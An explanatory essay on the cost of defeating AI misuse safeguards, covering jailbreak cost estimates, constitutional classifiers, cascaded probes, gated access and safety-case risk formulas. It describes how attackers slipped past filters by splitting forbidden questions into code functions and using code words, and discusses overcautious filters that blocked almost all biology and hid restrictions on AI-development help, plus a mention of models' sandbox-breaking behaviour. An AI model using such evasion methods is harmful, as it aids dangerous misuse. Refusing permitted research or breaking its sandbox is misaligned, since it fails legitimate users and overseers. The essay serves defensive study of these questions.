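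Attackers can also switch to another model. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques on each model. They used the results to estimate the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, which they define as one that works on at least 75% of harmful requests in a field such as chemistry or cyberattacks. The estimated cost was about 58 dollars for Grok 4.5 and about 278 dollars for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

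They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, estimates that the cost for those models is at least 14,000 dollars. The tests left out attacks that adapt to a model's answers, so a more capable attacker might succeed for less. Timm and colleagues warn that people could switch to another model when one refuses them. Stronger safeguards then protect the developer who pays for them, but some of the harm may only move to a competitor's model.

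### Skill, time and detection

Compute is a useful measure of effort because it doesn't depend on the attacker's hardware and puts gradient searches and rewritten prompts on the same scale. But for the models that Ehghaghi and colleagues tested, the compute needed is too cheap to deter anyone. A GCG run over 200 requests took between 3 and 10 hours on one GPU, or at most 3 minutes per request. If a GPU costs 2 dollars an hour to rent, each request costs at most 10 cents. Even a twentyfold increase would raise that to only 2 dollars.

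Skill can matter much more. Timm and colleagues also had one experienced tester build 500 combinations of the same techniques by hand. On Grok 4.5, 385 of the 500 were universal jailbreaks, compared with 63 of the 1,000 random ones, so the expert's attempts were about 12 times as likely to work. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, they were about 26 times as likely to work. An attempt takes roughly the same compute whoever designs it, so a count of FLOPs doesn't measure this difference.

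The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures effort in experts' time. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart. Experts needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one and more than 7 hours in the other, about 40 times as long. The institute expects a novice would need far longer. At 100 dollars an hour, 7 hours of an expert's time costs 700 dollars, thousands of times the cost of the compute for a GCG attack on a small open model.

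Measuring attacks by time also gives a different picture of how much protection varies between kinds of harm. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a member of the institute, gives jailbreak times of 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content, a 30-fold difference. This is only loosely comparable with the fivefold difference in compute, because the models, categories and attackers were all different. Still, a developer who relied only on compute could badly misjudge which requests are well protected.

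Measures of compute and working time leave out the attacker's risk of getting caught. Some providers look for malicious users and ban them, so an attacker can lose an account after any failed attempt. If each attempt has a 2% chance of leading to a ban, an attacker has an 82% chance of making ten attempts without being banned but only a 13% chance of making a hundred. Counting this risk can reverse a ranking of attacks based on compute. Templates take little compute, but the provider sees every attempt. Running GCG on a downloaded model takes far more compute, but the provider sees nothing until the attacker tries the finished string.

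## AI developers concentrating safeguards on the most damaging misuse

A developer may have good reason to devote most of its defences to a kind of misuse that hardly anyone attempts. Suppose people use a chatbot to commit 10,000 frauds a year, with an average loss of 1,000 dollars each, for a total of 10 million dollars. Suppose there is also a one-in-1,000 chance each year that someone uses it to carry out a biological attack costing 100 billion dollars. The expected loss from the biological attack is 100 million dollars a year, ten times the loss from fraud. If the developer has four units of defence that work as in the earlier two-attack example, it should devote 3.15 to biological misuse and 0.85 to fraud.

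In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards against helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and kept its existing protections for other kinds of misuse.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets capability thresholds at which a model needs stronger protection. A model needs AI Safety Level 3 protections once it could significantly help people with basic scientific training, such as an undergraduate degree, to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic applied these protections to Claude Opus 4 without having established whether it had reached that threshold. The model did clearly better than its predecessor on related tests, so Anthropic couldn't rule it out. The company also wanted practice with the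 safeguards before they became essential, and it reserved the right to remove them if it found that the model didn't need them.

Anthropic deliberately kept the extra safeguards narrow. It wrote in its announcement that they aren't meant to stop misuse unrelated to CBRN weapons, jailbreaks that work on only some questions, or requests for a single well-known fact, such as the chemical formula for sarin. At first, the new filters covered only biological weapons.

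The company's explanation is that making such a weapon takes a lot of knowledge and skill, often fails and usually has steps where people get stuck. Biosecurity experts told Anthropic that a model would add to the danger mostly by helping repeatedly over a long period. To get that much help, an attacker needs a universal jailbreak. Anthropic withholds the details of the scenarios to avoid encouraging attempts, so outsiders can't check how well the safeguards fit those scenarios.

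Filters on a company's own service don't prevent misuse of a stolen copy of the model, so ASL-3 also includes more than 100 security controls. One limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, which would slow down a thief because model files are very large.

### Filters trained on generated attacks

The filters are separate language models that check what users ask and what Claude answers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how they trained them:

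1. They wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden subjects. The one for chemical weapons permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids helping someone purify restricted chemicals.
2. A language model without safety training generated questions and answers on both kinds of subject.
3. The team translated and reworded these examples and disguised them with known jailbreaks. A language model also wrote new attacks.
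4. They trained one classifier to check each prompt and another to check the answer as it appears. After every token, the output classifier estimates whether the whole answer will be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a limit.

Training the filters this way resembles adversarial training, except that the attacks come from descriptions of known techniques rather than from a new search for the classifier's weaknesses at every training step. When a new danger appears, the developer can edit the constitution and retrain the filters without changing the chat model. Anthropic aims to strengthen its filters within days or weeks of finding a jailbreak.

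Sharma and colleagues first had people attack a prototype. They invited 405 participants, about 183 of whom were active, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got answers to ten forbidden questions. The table compares the prototype with a later version.

| | Prototype | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden subject | CBRN weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Test | About 4,720 hours of attacks by people | Automated jailbreaks, including unfamiliar ones |
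| Result | None of 113 reports answered all ten questions in even half the detail of an unguarded model | Under 5% of jailbreaks succeeded, compared with 86% without the filters |
| Effect on ordinary traffic | Refused about 44% | Refused 0.38 percentage points more than without filters |
| Added compute per answer | Higher than in the later version | 23.7% |

The estimate of human testing hours is rough, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. More importantly, that testing was done on a different system from the one with low overhead. The human-tested system refused 44% of requests, so a company could hardly sell it as a chatbot. The version practical enough to use had faced only automated attacks.

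The same study contains some evidence that broader coverage leads to more wrongful refusals. When the researchers used their improved method with the CBRN constitution, the filters wrongly refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic, several times the increase for chemical weapons alone. The two sets of filters may have differed in other ways, but when more subjects are forbidden, a larger number of harmless questions will naturally be close to one of them.

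Participants did extract some harmful information, mostly by rewording a question until it looked innocent or by getting very long answers that happened to score well, but the most successful participant got fully detailed answers to only six of the ten questions. Sharma and colleagues used this result in a simple model of a project with many steps. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, the chance of getting one at every step is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%, for ten steps and about 0.004% for twenty. These figures assume that the steps are independent and that a vague answer is useless, so they overstate the protection if the attacker can fill the gaps from other sources.

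### The 2026 successor

Attackers later found ways past these filters. They split a forbidden question into harmless-looking pieces, for example across the functions of a computer program, and had the model put it back together. They also had the model answer in code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemicals, so that a filter checking only the answer did not detect the harmful content. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that these attacks also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on a test of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another.

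Their remedy is a classifier that reads the answer together with the question. It was about twice as hard to break as the older filters but took 50% more compute, so they added a first screen that uses less compute. In the final version, this screen is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the chat model's own activations. The model already computes those activations to write the answer, so the probe adds almost no compute. If the probe's score is high, a separate classifier examines the conversation, and the system combines the two scores.

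In the table, a jailbreak is serious if it got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| Filters | Attempts | Serious jailbreaks | Ordinary traffic refused | Compute (older filters = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older filters | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Question and answer read together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
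| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

People spent about 1,736 hours attacking the final version, and nobody found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions. They found one serious jailbreak in 198,000 attempts, but that count is too small to show that this version is the most robust. At the older filters' rate, they would have found about four on average, and there was about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Skilled testers outside the main programme also found universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers, though this took a lot of effort and automated tools.

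Cunningham and colleagues compare the new refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 study. But the older type of filter refused only 0.073% in their own comparison, so the new design explains little of the fall. They also compare the filters' compute with one another, not with the chat model's. If the older filters added about 24% to the compute for each answer, as they did in 2025, the newest would add less than 1%.

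### How a cheap screen lowers the average cost

Suppose a thorough classifier takes 3 units of compute per conversation and a smaller one takes 1. Checking 1,000 conversations with the thorough classifier alone takes 3,000 units. If the small classifier checks all of them and passes on the most suspicious 10%, the total is

$$1{,}000 \times 1 + 100 \times 3 = 1{,}300 \text{ units},$$

a saving of 57%. These are roughly the proportions in Cunningham and colleagues' system with two classifiers. The small classifier accounts for 77% of the total, so the best way to save more is to make the screen cheaper. The probe takes almost no compute and passes on about 5.5% of conversations, which leaves $55 \times 3 = 165$ units, about an eighth of the 1,300.

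The small classifier can flag conversations liberally because it only sends them for a closer look and doesn't refuse anything. But the thorough classifier never sees an attack that the small one misses. If the small classifier catches 98% of attacks and the thorough one catches 95% of those, the system stops 93%. The compute saving also depends on flagging few conversations. If the small classifier flagged two thirds of all conversations, the system would use as much compute as the thorough classifier alone.

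OpenAI also screens in stages for biological misuse. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a fast classifier checks only whether a conversation is about biology, and one that uses more compute then examines those that are. This saves compute because most conversations are about something else. It would save much less for a subject like programming, which makes up a large share of chatbot conversations.

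### Restricting who can use a capability

Sorting requests by subject is also a poor way to prevent cyberattacks, because defenders look for the same weaknesses in computer systems as attackers do. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore also restrict who can use their models' strongest cyber capabilities.

According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches the critical level of cyber capability in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework if it can find unknown vulnerabilities in secure systems, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out this level for its upcoming model GPT-6 Astra, and it paused any work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. It had taken the same approach in 2025, when its models began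 to show advanced biology capabilities. Like Anthropic with Claude Opus 4, OpenAI acted before it was sure that the model had reached the threshold.

By September, OpenAI had classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that, in expert-led tests, the model found unknown vulnerabilities in a browser and in the core of an operating system and built working attacks on them. OpenAI still planned a broad release, but Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*, reports that only a limited group of testers would get the model's full power. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, links this caution to an earlier break-in by other OpenAI models at the AI company Hugging Face.

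Anthropic sells the same underlying model in two versions. In June 2026, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave Claude Mythos 5, which has some safeguards removed, to what it called a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. When Fable's filters flag a request, a less capable model answers it. This fallback makes false alarms less disruptive, since the user gets a weaker answer instead of a refusal.

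The latest versions, from November 2026, keep this division. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocks most biology research and high-risk cyber tasks such as writing code to exploit a vulnerability. Organisations can apply for Mythos through one verification programme for cybersecurity and another for the life sciences. The safeguards also check for patterns of misuse across several requests, which makes it harder to hide a dangerous project by splitting it into innocent-looking parts.

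These measures take staff and time as well as compute. At the end of November, Anthropic postponed pretraining its next generation of models from November to January and moved dozens of employees to cybersecurity, monitoring and safeguards, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay a precaution and said no incident had prompted it.

### From hours of evasion to expected harm

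Hours of testing are of little use unless a developer knows how many are enough. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, distinguishes cases that rest on a model's inability to do serious harm from "control" cases, which rest on the safeguards around a capable model. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed example of a control case, with a formula that converts the effort needed to evade safeguards into expected harm.

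Their formula for the yearly risk is

$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

where $a$ is the number of serious attempts a year and $D$ the damage if one succeeds. The function $p(t)$ is the chance of success for someone who spends time $t$ on an attempt, and $f(t)$ describes how long people are willing to spend. The developer calculates this risk with the assistant and again for a world without it. The difference is the harm that the assistant adds.

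Safeguards enter through the time an attempt takes. If someone needs answers to $r$ requests and can make $Q$ useful requests a day, the work takes $r/Q$ days with an unguarded assistant. If evading the safeguards for those requests takes a further $E(r)$ days, then

$$p_{\text{guarded}}\bigl(r/Q + E(r)\bigr) = p_{\text{unguarded}}\bigl(r/Q\bigr)$$

The attacker therefore reaches the same chance of success, but later, and more people give up before they get there.

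Suppose ten people a year make a serious attempt, one in ten of those who complete the work succeeds, and each success causes $1 billion in damage. The work requires 300 requests, made at five a day.

| Situation | Days needed | People who persist that long | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 200 | 1% | 10 million dollars |
| Assistant without safeguards | 60 | 20% | 200 million dollars |
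| Assistant whose safeguards take 60 days to evade | 120 | 5% | 50 million dollars |

The unguarded assistant adds 190 million dollars to the expected loss, and the safeguards cut this to 40 million. The developer releases the model only if the added loss is below a limit set in advance.

To estimate $E(r)$, Clymer and colleagues propose paying a team to get harmful requests past the safeguards and recording how long it takes. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account, and the company adds that time whenever it would have banned a tester's account. This includes part of the burden that detection places on attackers, which a count of FLOPs leaves out.

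Testing continues after release, because someone may publish a universal jailbreak that cuts $E(r)$ to almost nothing. In the constructed example, the expected loss would then climb back towards 200 million dollars, but not immediately, because each attempt takes weeks. In a simulation by Clymer and colleagues, which used illustrative numbers, the risk took three months to pass the limit after such a jailbreak appeared. A developer who improved the safeguards or restricted access within one month would be in time.

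This argument works for long projects like the ones Anthropic worries about, but much less well for harm that takes only a few answers or a few days, as some cyberattacks might. Clymer and colleagues leave fast-moving threats as an open problem. They also admit that some of the model's assumptions are false. One is that the number of attempts stays fixed, when a very helpful assistant might tempt more people to try.

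Another assumption is that the developer keeps the safeguards switched on. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filters for biological weapons were off for 11 months in 133 million exchanges with contractors. When the company disclosed this in August 2026, it downgraded its February verdict. A test of how hard the filters are to evade can't reveal such a failure.

### Harms outside the narrow target

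The ASL-3 filters do not protect victims of fraud and harassment, which are far more common than attempts to build biological weapons. The 30-fold difference in the UK AI Security Institute's jailbreak times fits a policy of defending much more heavily against biological misuse than against other harms.

Anthropic replies that its baseline protections, including training models to refuse dangerous requests, still apply to every model. It has also added cheap monitoring with wider coverage. According to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, Claude now assesses many conversations for harm right after answering and records the type and urgency of any problem. On Fable 5, this catches 78% of the harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Because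 it only flags conversations for later review, it can't prevent a fraudster from receiving an answer, though it can help the company ban the fraudster afterwards.

### Guessing the probability of a catastrophe

The case for concentrating on rare attacks depends on how likely they are, which nobody can measure. In the example of fraud and a biological attack, if the yearly chance of the biological attack is one in 100,000 instead of one in 1,000, its expected loss falls to 1 million dollars, a tenth of the loss from fraud. The same rule then gives 3.15 units to fraud and 0.85 to biological misuse. We can't tell from experience which probability is right, because a century without an attack would be unsurprising in either case.

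Developers partly avoid this problem by basing their decisions on what a model can do, which they can test. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic found in tests that Fable 5 could give a would-be maker of biological weapons "significant uplift". There is also some evidence of people trying. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports that Anthropic announced in September 2026 that it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Neither finding establishes a yearly probability, but both make it harder to argue that the probability is negligible.

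Clymer and colleagues call their formula a toy model with very uncertain inputs, and argue that it is still generally better than no model. A developer can choose pessimistic values to be safe, but if every input is pessimistic, the result will overstate the danger and the developer will restrict its product for little benefit.

### Researchers whose work looks dangerous

Those restrictions mainly affect people with legitimate reasons to ask. Scientists have to grow some pathogens to make vaccines against them, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. An average refusal rate doesn't show how much these people are affected. If biology research makes up 0.5% of a chatbot's traffic and all the mistaken refusals fall on it, an overall rate of 0.05% means that the chatbot refuses one research question in ten.

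At launch, Anthropic's Fable 5 blocked almost all biology questions, and the company acknowledged that its safeguards were stricter than ideal. Anthropic also restricted help with developing advanced language models, at first without making the restriction visible to users. After complaints, it agreed to show when the restriction applied, and a spokesperson said, "We made the wrong tradeoff" (Fortune, 2026).

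Anthropic has since narrowed the filters several times. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, mostly by letting through everyday questions about health and education. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false alarms in cybersecurity, partly because users may now look for vulnerabilities, though not write code to exploit them. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the latest safeguards are as robust as before, but all these figures come from the company itself.

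Companies use verification to give researchers access to blocked capabilities they need. This lets a developer keep strict filters for the public without denying help to a vaccine laboratory. But it also shifts part of the burden onto researchers, who have to apply and accept monitoring. In 2025, Anthropic offered exemptions to organisations it already had a relationship with and whose legitimacy and security it had checked. A university laboratory can meet these terms more easily than a student or an independent scientist.
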